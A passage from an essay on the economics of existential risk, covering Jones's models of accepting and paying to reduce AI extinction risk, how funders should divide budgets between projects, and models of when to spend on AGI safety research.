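A whole society faces a similar choice when a technology makes people richer but might kill them all. The value of what remains after a good outcome is then the living standard of everyone alive, and it is much less reasonable to ignore it. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, considers an AI system that raises consumption by a rate g each year while it runs but has a probability δ each year of ending humanity. If society runs it for T years, expected utility is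 proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is today's consumption per person, u is the utility of consumption, and death has a utility of zero. This is again a probability of survival multiplied by the value of what is left, except that society now gives up safety to get money. Running the system a little longer is worthwhile until

u(c)/(u'(c)c) = g/δ.

The left side is the fear of ruin divided by consumption, which is also the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value the remaining life of a 40-year-old at around $10 million. With perhaps 40 years remaining, that is about $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption.

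Jones assumed that AI raises growth to 10% a year and chose two illustrative extinction risks, 1% and 2% a year. With the lower risk, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. Under logarithmic utility this multiple is 6 + ln c, with today's consumption set at 1, so ln c must rise by 4 and consumption must grow 55-fold. This takes 40 years, with about a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.

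With an R of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the multiple is 7c − 1. Consumption needs to rise only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of 4%. With an R of 3, the system runs for 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not run the system at all under any of the three functions, because g/δ is only 5, which is below the starting multiple of 6.

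All three functions give the same value for life today and for a little extra consumption, but they give different values for great wealth. Under logarithmic utility, a 55-fold increase in consumption raises utility from 6 to 10, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is better than a certain 6. With an R of 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would improve on today's life by only a sixth and would not justify an extinction risk above one in seven.

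Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk when society adopts AI. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year.

| R | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

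The limit of one in seven falls to 7.1% when R is 2 because ordinary growth would eventually provide half of the benefit anyway. When R is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

The last column shows that a more concave utility function does not always make society cautious. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones describes them as in the same units as existential risk. Caring more about the distant future strengthens this effect. When he lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, with an R of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because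 longer lives now add people to a future that counts for almost as much as the present.

These results depend on an R above 1, but evidence about the value of life suggests that R may be lower. In slides discussing Jones's work, the economist Danial Lashkari relates R to how quickly the value of life rises with income. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 1% rise in income should raise the value of life by (R + 1/6)%. Studies have found increases of about 0.5% to 1%, which implies an R of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

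If R were 0.5, society in Jones's first model would never choose to stop running the AI at an annual risk of 1%. Expected utility would grow without limit even as the chance of survival fell towards zero. This is a good reason not to extend the estimates to incomes 55 times today's, but it also means that Jones's cautious results do not follow from what people currently pay for safety. Most other evidence on individuals puts R above 1, as in the dispute over philanthropic investment, and nobody has observed how people value their lives at the incomes the model reaches.

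### Paying for safety out of income

In the second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of its income society should spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up nearly 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

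In this model the catastrophe, if it comes, happens at the end of a period in which people have already paid for safety. The payment lowers their consumption in that period whether or not they survive it. What they stand to lose is V, the value of their remaining lives, which does not depend on how much they spent. The best level of spending x satisfies

u'(c) = −δ'(x) × βV,

where δ(x) is the probability of extinction and β discounts the future. The left side is the cost of giving up another dollar of consumption today, and the right side is the reduction in risk it buys multiplied by the value of the future. V plays the same part as the fixed value of survival in the funder's problem, and a larger V always justifies more spending.

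Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. With an R of 2, society should spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also value future generations as much as one more population of today's size, that share rises to 29.5%.

Curvature has a different effect here than in the first paper. With the value of life held fixed, logarithmic utility raises spending from 15.8% of GDP to about 18%, and an R of 3 lowers it to about 14%. People with sharply curved utility suffer more from a large cut in present consumption, so they buy slightly less safety. In the first paper, they gained little from becoming very rich, so they accepted much less risk. Curvature therefore makes people pay more for survival if the money they give up would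 have been useful only in a good future, and less if it would have been useful in every future.

The effectiveness of spending matters more. Jones ran the model ten million times with the risk drawn evenly from 0% to 2%, and with wide ranges for the length of the period, the value of life and the share of the risk that spending can remove. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These results follow from his chosen ranges and are not evidence that safety research can remove a given share of the risk.

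Lashkari makes the related criticism that, while it was fairly clear what reducing Covid-19 deaths involved and what it cost, it is much less clear what a society would get by spending several per cent of GDP on AI safety. He also points out that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how people develop it, so a society may not be able to decide how fast to go separately from how much to spend on safety. And he questions whether human extinction is only as bad as the deaths of all living individuals, as Jones's main calculations assume. If it is worse, V is too small and the model recommends too little spending.

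### When a richer society buys more safety

Jones's models resolve the risk with one decision, but a society that survives one dangerous technology will soon face another. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, over an unlimited future. If it never approaches zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls quickly enough that its sum over all future time is finite.

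Faster technological progress may be safer if each level of technology has its own hazard rate, because passing through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the risk incurred there. This argument assumes that every technology speeds up equally. If dangerous technologies accelerate while protective ones do not, the total risk can become infinite. When the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than living with it, acceleration has no clear effect on the risk.

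Their next model offers a reason the hazard rate might fall. Technology at level A allows consumption of up to A but also increases the danger. Society can choose to consume only a fraction x of that maximum. Consumption is then C = Ax, and the hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety a luxury. A poor society gains a lot from each new product and has a less valuable future to protect, so it adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive. A rich society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so the hazard rate can rise and then fall as society gets richer.

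Once society starts to give up consumption for safety, the best policy balances the utility lost by consuming 1% less against the value of the reduction in risk. Their formulas then imply

hazard rate = C × u'(C)/(βV),

where V is now the value of civilisation's whole future. Apart from β, this is the inverse of the fear of ruin measured in units of current consumption. A society accepts less danger when it has more to lose relative to what it would gain by consuming more.

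If R is 2, then C × u'(C) equals 1/C and V is bounded, so in a society that is already rich, each doubling of consumption roughly halves the hazard rate. With steady growth, the total risk is finite, and civilisation may last indefinitely. If utility is logarithmic, C × u'(C) is constant, and the hazard rate falls only because V rises roughly in proportion to time. The hazard rate then falls roughly as 1/t, which is too slow to keep the total risk finite, so even the society's own best policy leads to eventual catastrophe with probability 1. The society accepts this because it discounts the distant future and never stops wanting to be richer.

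## Dividing a budget between projects

A funder that knows how much to spend on prevention still has to choose what to spend it on. The economist Steven Landsburg argued in 1997 that the many donors who divide their money among several charities should pick one. According to *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, he reasoned that if a donor's first dollar does the most good at a particular charity, the second will too, and so on until the money is spent. The entry makes an exception for gifts so large, or charities so small, that the best opportunities run out and the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

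### How returns decide the division

Landsburg's argument works if returns are linear and the benefits of different projects add up. Suppose every $100 million given to project A adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success, and the same amount given to project B adds 1 point. Each dollar given to B then does half as much good as it would at A, so B should get nothing.

Funders apply this rule when they rank projects by the cost of removing one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests they should be eager to pay up to about $5.4 million per basis point. This figure is what the average cost would be if all the money available for reducing existential risk were just enough to eliminate it. It equals the cost of the next basis point only if returns are linear.

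With logarithmic returns, which are plausible when difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, the funder should spread its money. Let project i add aᵢ × ln xᵢ to the chance of success, where xᵢ is spending on the project and aᵢ is its weight. Another dollar then adds aᵢ/xᵢ. If this were higher for one project than for another, the funder could gain by moving a dollar between them, so at the best division it equals the same number λ for every project. Each project therefore gets xᵢ = aᵢ/λ. These amounts must add up to the budget W, which means that λ is the sum of the weights divided by W, and

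xᵢ = W × aᵢ/(a₁ + … + aₙ).

A project with twice the weight gets twice the money. If A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, a funder with $3 billion should give $2 billion to A and $1 billion to B.

For other constant values of relative risk aversion (R), another dollar for project i adds aᵢ × xᵢ^(−R), and the same steps make spending proportional to aᵢ^(1/R). With weights of 2 and 1, project A gets 59% of the budget if R is 2, 80% if R is 0.5 and 99.9% if R is 0.1. As R approaches zero, A's share approaches 100%, which matches Landsburg's advice.

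If each project has a known threshold, the funder should complete as many as it can afford and give the rest nothing. Suppose four equally valuable projects cost $2 billion, $3 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion, and each is worthless until it is finished. A funder with $10 billion should complete the three cheapest. The remaining $1 billion would achieve nothing if spent on the fourth.

When the projects differ in value, a funder who ranks them by value per dollar can choose the wrong ones. A project that costs $6 billion and adds 7 points ranks above two others that each cost $5 billion and add 5 points. But a funder with the same $10 billion who pays for the first project can't afford either of the others, which together would have added 10 points.

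Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators for a similar mistake, which the paper calls myopic marginalism. The evaluators predict the effect of the next dollar from the effect of the last one. In the paper's example, a farmer wants to clear lumps of hardened magma from her field, and each takes two people to lift. One worker alone would move nothing. If the farmer concludes that the next worker would also move nothing, she will never hire anyone. She should instead compare what teams of different sizes can do.

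The value of a donation is easy to estimate when the project's threshold is known. A water treatment plant provides no benefit until someone has covered its fixed costs, then a roughly constant benefit for each day it runs. Campaigns against oppressive customs are harder to judge. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had abandoned it, but nobody could have predicted how large that minority had to be. Côté and Steuwer doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the value of a donation to such a campaign.

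Past returns are a poor guide here, but the funder can still draw a success curve without knowing the tipping point. If every number of converts is equally likely to be the tipping point, the curve is a straight line, and the next convert is worth winning even if none of the earlier ones changed anything. This estimate is weak because it rests on almost no evidence.

### Rival approaches and joint requirements

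Projects aimed at a single catastrophe rarely just add up. Sometimes they are rival approaches, any one of which would be enough, such as two designs for a vaccine. Sometimes they are joint requirements, such as a vaccine and the factories to produce it. If the projects succeed independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) if either is enough, and p₁ × p₂ if both are needed.

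Suppose each project's cost is drawn independently from the running example's distribution, which has a median of $10 billion. The table shows the chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

| Budget | Either is enough, all on one | Either is enough, even split | Both are needed, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 27% | 26% | 2% |
| $20 billion | 68% | 75% | 25% |
| $100 billion | 94% | 98% | 74% |

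If both projects are needed, putting everything into one of them gives no chance of success at any budget.

With rival approaches and $4 billion, funding one project is slightly better than splitting the money evenly between two. Each project has a 14.2% chance of success with $2 billion and a 27.1% chance with $4 billion. The even split therefore produces more successes on average (0.283 against 0.271), but 2% of the time both projects succeed, and the second success adds nothing. Giving one project $3.5 billion and the other $0.5 billion is worse than either option, with a 25.9% chance of at least one success. The even split becomes better than funding one project at a budget of about $4.8 billion.

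A concave success curve is not enough to make spreading worthwhile between rivals. If each cost follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance that both projects fail is

e^(−x₁/m) × e^(−x₂/m) = e^(−W/m),

which is the same however the funder divides the money. For spreading to help, the chance that the next dollar completes a project, given that all the earlier dollars failed to, must fall as spending rises. In the running example it rises until spending on a project reaches about $1.4 billion and falls after that.

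This also limits how many rival projects a funder should support. If there were plenty of equally promising approaches, a funder with $20 billion should give $3.3 billion to each of six, for a 79% chance that at least one succeeds. Giving $1 billion to each of 20 would lower the chance to 72%.

When both projects must succeed, there is reason to balance spending between them even if the returns to each are linear. Suppose each billion adds 4 percentage points to the first project's chance of success and 2 points to the second's. An even split of $20 billion gives chances of 40% and 20%, and an 8% chance that both succeed. Moving a third of the second project's money to the first lowers that joint chance to 7.1%. The first project doesn't warrant extra money just because each dollar adds more points to its chance, since the best split depends on the proportion by which another dollar raises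 each project's chance.

All these figures assume the two projects' costs are independent. If the projects have the same unknown cost, perhaps because both depend on the same scientific idea, splitting $20 billion between rivals gives only a 50% chance of success, compared with 68% for giving it all to one. When both projects are needed, a shared cost raises the chance from 25% to 50%. A funder who spreads money among rival approaches should therefore look for ones that would fail for different reasons.

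A small donor should usually still give to one project, but which one depends on whether success requires both projects or only one. Suppose others have put $10 billion into one project and $2 billion into the other. Another $10 million does about ten times as much good at the less-funded project as at the other if both are needed, but only 1.6 times as much if either is enough. *Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden, 2019) likewise finds that the most persuasive reasons for giving to several charities apply to large grant-making institutions, not to typical individual donors.

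### Large charities and start-ups

Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, gives opposite advice for large and small charities. He argues that donors to large charities that can easily expand should not diversify, because splitting donations lowers the expected good unless the charities are exactly equally effective. His example is Vegan Outreach, a leafleting group that had a budget of about $1 million. He thought another few hundred thousand dollars would have roughly linear value, with slightly diminishing returns because the group would have visited the best schools and hired the best staff first.

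In a start-up charity, returns can diminish much faster. The first few employees may be far better than anyone the charity could hire later, and even with millions in funding, an organisation takes time to grow. The charity that can best use a donor's first dollar may no longer be the best choice after it has received $100,000. Tomasik therefore advises large donors to spread their money among start-ups.

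He also points out that seed money can determine whether a start-up launches. This threshold qualifies his advice. A donor who spreads money so thinly that no charity can launch achieves nothing, so the donor should give each chosen start-up enough to begin before funding another.

Tomasik's other reason to spread money is that a donor who tries several start-ups can learn which work best. It may be worth funding one that looks inferior in case it turns out better than expected. Suppose approach A adds 1 percentage point per $100 million. Approach B has a 25% chance of adding 3 points per $100 million and otherwise adds nothing, so it averages 0.75. A funder who must commit $1 billion immediately should put it all into A and gain 10 points. If a $100 million trial of B would reveal whether it works, the funder should run the trial first. It would gain 30 points if B works and 9 if it does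 not, or 14.25 on average.

The trial is useful only if the funder can tell what happened. A charity that distributes leaflets can survey readers, but a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe may succeed without knowing it, so it has to learn from intermediate results, such as whether a research method solves its test problems.

Tomasik thinks a donor could in theory escape diminishing returns by funding hundreds of start-ups, none of which would receive too much, but that this would be difficult in practice. It had taken him years to find a few charities with budgets of about $1 million that he considered exceptional. Hiring staff to find more would help, but their choices would differ slightly from his. He guessed that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million. If R is constant, this implies an R between about 0.10 and 0.17, which is much closer to linear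 than to logarithmic utility.

He applies the same reasoning to careers. Two altruists are choosing between start-up companies, each with an independent 3% chance of paying an employee $10 million. The chance that at least one of them gets rich is 3% if they join the same company and 5.9% if they join different ones. Separating is better if money beyond the first $10 million is worth much less. It doesn't lower either person's chance of getting rich, because each company's chance is the same whether one of them joins or both do. With the $4 billion budget above, by contrast, halving the money nearly halved each project's chance of success.

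### Wanting to have made the difference

Besides diminishing returns, fear of backing a failure may lead some donors to spread their money. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets*, Ozy and Scott (2014) debate whether donors should diversify, and Scott complains that the discussion confuses "disaster aversion" (the fear of failure) with "low-hanging fruit" (diminishing returns).

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine this fear in *On the desire to make a difference*. They imagine Mustafa, who has $1,000 and is choosing between a charity that distributes malaria bednets and one that treats parasitic worms. He considers bednets slightly better on average, but he thinks each programme has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he gives everything to bednets, there is a 50% chance that his money achieves nothing, and splitting it could lower this chance to 25%. If he splits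 it for this reason, he is averse to risk in the difference he makes himself, which is not the same as being averse to risk in how good the world will be.

A funder of prevention can fall into the same reasoning. Suppose the chance of success without its help is 50%. Spending its whole budget on programme A would add 10 percentage points if A works, and spending it all on programme B would add 9 points if B works. Smaller sums would add proportionally less. Each programme has an independent 50% chance of working.

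| | All on A | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the money has no effect | 50% | 25% |
| Average number of points added | 5 | 4.75 |
| Overall chance of success | 55% | 54.75% |
| Average square root of points added | 1.58 | 1.86 |

A funder that judges its work by the square root of the points it adds to the chance of success will split the money, and so accept a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. Its mistake is to apply the square root separately to the cases where each programme works or fails. Everyone else is affected only by the overall chance of success, which is higher if all the money goes to A.

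The funder could instead care only about how its own projects changed the outcome. If they can never do harm, the difference they make is either 0 (no change) or 1 (a catastrophe prevented), and even a very cautious funder will maximise the chance of success. If a project might backfire, caution can again conflict with maximising that chance. Suppose a cautious project would prevent the catastrophe in 4% of cases and never cause it, while a bold one would prevent it in 10% and cause it in 5%. Starting from 50%, the cautious project raises the chance of success to 54% and the bold one to 55%. A funder who counts causing a catastrophe as twice as bad as preventing one is good will choose the cautious project, even though the bold one makes success more likely.

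Greaves and colleagues give a general proof that uses a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world's value will be 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends at 10 or 21. Anyone who cares only about the world should choose B, since both options give a 50% chance of 10, but the other outcome is 21 under B and only 20 under A. But an agent who values the square root of the difference made will prefer A's certain 10, and would do so unless B added at least 40 on tails. Any agent averse to this kind of risk will make the same mistake if B's advantage over A, here 21 rather than 20, is small enough.

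Such agents can also make things worse together. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both people choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain. Each instead chooses the safe one to be sure of personally saving somebody, and together they save four lives but also do some harm. Greaves and colleagues admit that this argument is not entirely conclusive, because someone could deny that benevolent people must avoid such outcomes.

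They don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. It might come from a wish for a meaningful life, and morality may involve more than benevolence. The funder that refuses the bold project, for instance, might think it has a special duty not to cause a catastrophe. But many donors hope to find meaning by being benevolent, and Greaves and colleagues doubt that these donors can coherently do so by acting against what benevolence recommends.

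St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, tries to repair the idea. One of his proposals is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with which state of the world. In the coin example, the worst and best results are 0 and 10 if the agent does nothing, 10 and 20 under A, and 10 and 21 under B. A adds 10 to both results, while B adds 10 to the worst and 11 to the best, so B is better. With only two possible outcomes, the repaired view always favours the option with the higher probability of success. It avoids the mistake, but it doesn't itself give the funder a reason to diversify.

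Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that a donor who gives extra weight to bad outcomes for the world can have good reason to divide money between charities. Her argument doesn't appeal to the difference the donor makes. Snowden disagrees, and holds that we should reject risk aversion when we choose for other people. If the payoff is binary, the dispute doesn't affect how options rank, because Buchak's risk function still ranks them by their probability of success.

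Her other argument, which is about ambiguity, does apply to a binary payoff. An ambiguity-averse person dislikes gambles whose probabilities are unclear. Suppose experts hold two rival theories of the danger, and the funder can't say how likely either is. Spending everything on one programme gives a 60% chance of success under the first theory and 40% under the second, while a split gives 49% under both. A funder who gives the theories equal odds should spend everything on the one programme, because its average chance of success is 50%, compared with 49% for the split. But a funder who judges each plan by its lowest chance of success should split, because 49% is better than 40%.

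## When to spend

A funder must also divide its budget between years. Money held back earns a return, but the danger may arrive before the funder has spent it.

Suppose the danger arrives at the end of this decade with probability q, and otherwise at the end of the next. The funder spends x of its budget W now and invests the rest, which grows by a factor G before the funder spends it in the next decade. Total spending is x if the danger arrives early and x + G(W − x) if it arrives late. With a success curve U, the chance of success is

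q × U(x) + (1 − q) × U(x + G(W − x)).

Spending another dollar now helps if the danger arrives early. If it arrives late, the funder has one more dollar of early work but lacks the G dollars it would have had by waiting. At the best division, the gain and the loss are equal:

q × U'(x) = (1 − q) × (G − 1) × U'(x + G(W − x)).

If U is a straight line, the funder should either save everything or spend everything. It should save if (1 − q) × G is greater than 1, so if money doubles in a decade, it should save unless q is above 50%. If U is curved, the funder should usually do some of each. The table shows the share it should spend in the first decade when q is 20%, for several constant values of relative risk aversion (R).

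| R | Money doubles | Money grows tenfold | Money grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 40% | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 84% |

A funder with an R of 0.5 saves nearly everything when returns are high. With logarithmic utility, it spends at least a fifth of its money now, however high the returns, because there is a one-in-five chance that only early spending will count. With an R of 2, very high returns make it save less, because a small sum will grow into as much as the funder can usefully spend.

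The lognormal cost in the running example gives an S-shaped curve, so the share to spend now depends on the size of the budget. If money doubles and q is 20%, a funder with $100 billion should spend 67% of it in the first decade, and a funder with $10 billion should spend 34%. A funder with less than about $8 billion should spend nothing in the first decade. With $1 billion, spending everything now gives a 6.2% chance of success. Waiting gives an 80% chance of having $2 billion in time, and spending that gives a 14.2% chance of success, so the overall chance is 11.3%.

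### Dickens's model of 2021

Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, extended this kind of calculation to two centuries. He treated all donors to AI safety as a single fund that decides once a decade how much to spend on research and how much to invest. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and it is friendly only if total research spending has by then reached an unknown requirement T. He gave both the date and the requirement lognormal distributions. Utility is zero if the research falls short and otherwise the logarithm of remaining capital, so the fund maximises the sum, over all decades t, of

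P(AGI arrives in t) × P(T ≤ total spent by t) × ln(capital left at t).

With a median AGI arrival date of around 2050, which Dickens took from surveys, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% of capital a year. With a median a decade away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI had not appeared. With a median a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

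The rate falls after the median date because the lognormal distribution has a long tail. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the longer the fund expects to keep waiting, so a dollar saved has more time to grow.

The earlier draft gave no value to leftover capital, so the only reason to save was to buy more research later. Sometimes waiting no longer helped, and the draft's solution was then to spend the whole budget at once. The low spending rates in the published version are therefore due in good part to the value Dickens placed on money after AGI.

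They also depend on the assumption that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. If a fund can buy a century's worth of research in one decade, the only risk of delaying is that AGI comes first. Dickens called this assumption unrealistic. He chose ten-year steps because his software could not handle yearly ones.

A commenter wrote that the field lacked people more than money, and asked how the model would apply to labour. Dickens reran it for a community that had 1% of the labour it needed and could grow by 20% a year through recruitment and training. With a 2050 median, the best plan in the model was to use all labour to build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. At that growth rate, the community would have about twice the labour it needed by 2050, while research done at the start would barely have raised the chance of success. Dickens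 was unsure whether he had modelled labour correctly, because a researcher, unlike a dollar, can work again the next year.

### Cook and Corlouer's model of 2022

The following year, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) recommended much faster spending. In its model, the funder buys research and influence. Research is the ability to make AGI safe given full control over the system, and influence is the funder's degree of control over how developers build it. Both accumulate from year to year but also decay.

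Write M for the funder's money, Y for the stock of research and I for the stock of influence, with yearly spending of x on research and z on influence. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the yearly changes are

M' = rM − x − z,

Y' = x^0.3 − 0.03Y,

I' = c × z^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

The growth rate r starts at 20%, roughly how fast the effective altruism community's money had been growing, and falls towards 8.5%. The factor c shrinks as more people compete to influence AI developers, which makes influence more expensive. Influence also fades, with a half-life of under three years.

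A formula combines research and influence into a single number, preparedness, written P. If AGI arrives when preparedness is P, the chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(−l(P − P₀))),

an S-shaped curve that passes 50% at P₀ and is steeper when l is larger. The funder maximises the average chance of success over all the dates on which AGI might arrive. A discount of 2% a year allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless, so a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

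Cook and Corlouer solve for the best schedule with optimal control theory, which gives each stock a shadow price: how much one more unit would raise the final chance of success. On the best schedule, the next dollar raises that chance equally whether it is spent on research, spent on influence or saved. So while money grows at 20% a year, the last dollar spent this year must do as much good as about $1.20 spent next year.

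The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 mean that returns diminish within each year. Doubling a year's research spending yields only 23% more research, and spreading a sum evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as spending it all in one, before interest and decay. This gives Cook and Corlouer's funder a reason to start early that Dickens's fund didn't have. Their funder, unlike his, also gets nothing from money left over after AGI. Both differences help explain the higher spending rates in the table, which are averages for 2022–2030 as a share of the funder's capital.

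| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row gives ranges because the post's figures differ between passages. Cook and Corlouer put the community's actual spending rate at no more than 3% and concluded that it should be at least 5%.

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending when AGI is near and the slowest when it is far away. If AGI is expected in 2030, money has little time to grow, but if it is decades away, the funder does better to save until it can afford a serious attempt. The timing of spending also matters less when AGI is far away. Compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely, the best schedule raises the discounted chance of success by 39% if the problem is of medium difficulty and the median AGI date is 2030, but by less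 than 2% if the problem is hard and the median is 2050.

### What their budget table implies

Cook and Corlouer also reported how the highest utility the funder can achieve changes with its starting money, which they put at $4 billion. Utility here is the discounted chance of success.

| Starting money | Utility | Gain from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 | |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 0.013 |
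| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 0.225 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.351 |

This is a utility function for money, and it is concave throughout, even though the success curve is S-shaped. Going from $400 million to $4 billion adds about 6 percentage points per billion, and going from $4 billion to $40 billion adds about 1. The curve bends less than a logarithm because each tenfold increase adds more than the last, whereas a logarithm would add the same amount each time. If R is constant over three successive rows, each gain between rows is 10^(1−R) times the previous one. This gives an R of about 0.4 for the smallest budgets, 0.3 for the middle ones and 0.8 for the largest.

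The S-shape disappears because it describes preparedness, and preparedness rises much more slowly than spending. If a budget w buys an amount of preparedness proportional to w^η, the curvature of utility in money is

R = (1 − η) + η × R_P,

where R_P is the curvature of the success curve in terms of the preparedness that the money buys. With an η of 0.3, R is negative only if R_P is below −2.3. As a rough reading of a more complicated model, an R of 0.3 corresponds to an R_P of about −1.3. The funder with a few hundred million dollars is on the convex part of the S in preparedness and on a concave curve in money.

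That funder should therefore save but not gamble. If it spends at once, it buys a little preparedness at the flat bottom of the S. Money that grows by 20% a year doubles in under four years, so the funder can wait and then spend enough to reach the steep part. A funder with $40 billion can reach the steep part immediately, and delay would only add to the risk that AGI arrives first. Consistent with this, Cook and Corlouer found that the richer funder spends at a much higher rate. They made an exception for a funder too poor to get off the flat part this century, and concluded that it should spend at a steadier rate.

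Gambling is a worse way to reach the steep part of the curve. If a funder with $40 million took a fair bet that gave it a one-in-eleven chance of ending up with $400 million and otherwise left it with $4 million, its expected utility would fall from 0.044 to 0.037. If a funder with $4 billion bet $2 billion on a fair coin toss, its expected utility would fall from 0.317 to about 0.303.

### Errors and omissions

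Readers found problems with the model soon after it appeared. The model can include a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI that prompts the funder to spend quickly. In one version, spending 10% of the money in the six months after the alarm raises utility by 36%. But a reader noticed that the value of this late spending depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars. That can happen when the model uses different exponents for spending before and after the alarm, because the ratio of x^0.3 to x^0.5 changes with the unit. The reader thought the mistakes made the numerical conclusions unreliable. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after the alarm, but accepted that there were other errors to work through.

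The same reader questioned the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money must anticipate how the others will respond, so the problem becomes a game that is much harder to solve. Cook thought one large funder was a fair approximation because donors to AI safety share a goal.

Another reader thought the model had to be wrong somewhere, because lowering the standard for grants enough to reach the recommended rates would clearly be a terrible idea. The exponents imply that there is always another, slightly worse project worth funding. But donors may run out of projects that do any good, or may damage the field's reputation by spending lavishly. The yearly curve would then flatten completely or turn downwards, and the funder would have to spread its spending over more years.

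Cook and Corlouer also built an alternative model, in which a community chooses between building its capacity and using it up on urgent work. In all its results, the most intense work began after the most likely year for AGI, and one reader suggested this might be a reason to reject the model. The timing is less strange than it sounds, because the most likely year in a wide lognormal distribution comes well before the median, so most of the probability falls after it.

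Cook and Corlouer thought the model's most serious omission was research funded by others. If universities and companies will do most of the work anyway, it hardly matters when the funder spends. Cook also said he had spent at least five minutes, and "sometimes no more," thinking about each of the model's roughly 40 adjustable inputs.

The $4 billion input was soon out of date. It was a share of an estimated $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, $17 billion of which was Bankman-Fried's fortune, and FTX collapsed within weeks. In Cook and Corlouer's table, halving the starting money lowers utility from 0.317 to 0.219, a larger loss than most of the gains they found from better timing.

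### How much accurate timelines are worth

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) then used the model to estimate how much utility a funder loses by being wrong about when AGI will arrive. It compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one from the forecasting site Metaculus with a median of 2039. A funder that was nearly certain of the later date, and then learned that the earlier forecast was right, could raise its utility by 35–40% by changing its spending schedule. A correction in the other direction raised utility by about 20%.

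A funder would gain almost nothing by revising its plans after a small change of opinion, such as moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier forecast. Near the best schedule, moving a dollar from one year to another makes almost no difference, so the loss from a small error grows roughly with the square of the error. In the two-decade example, a funder with $10 billion should spend $3.4 billion now. Spending $4.4 billion instead lowers its chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points, while spending all $10 billion now lowers it by 5 points.

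Cook's estimates compare schedules within one model, so they don't include the larger uncertainty about the model itself. An error in the success curve can also change the schedule drastically.

### Shorter timelines and more money

The spending rates recommended in 2021 and 2022 were for a smaller field with more time. Cook and Corlouer's most urgent case had a median eight years away. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers three scenarios in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 in the short scenario, in 2035 in the medium one and in 2045 in the long one.

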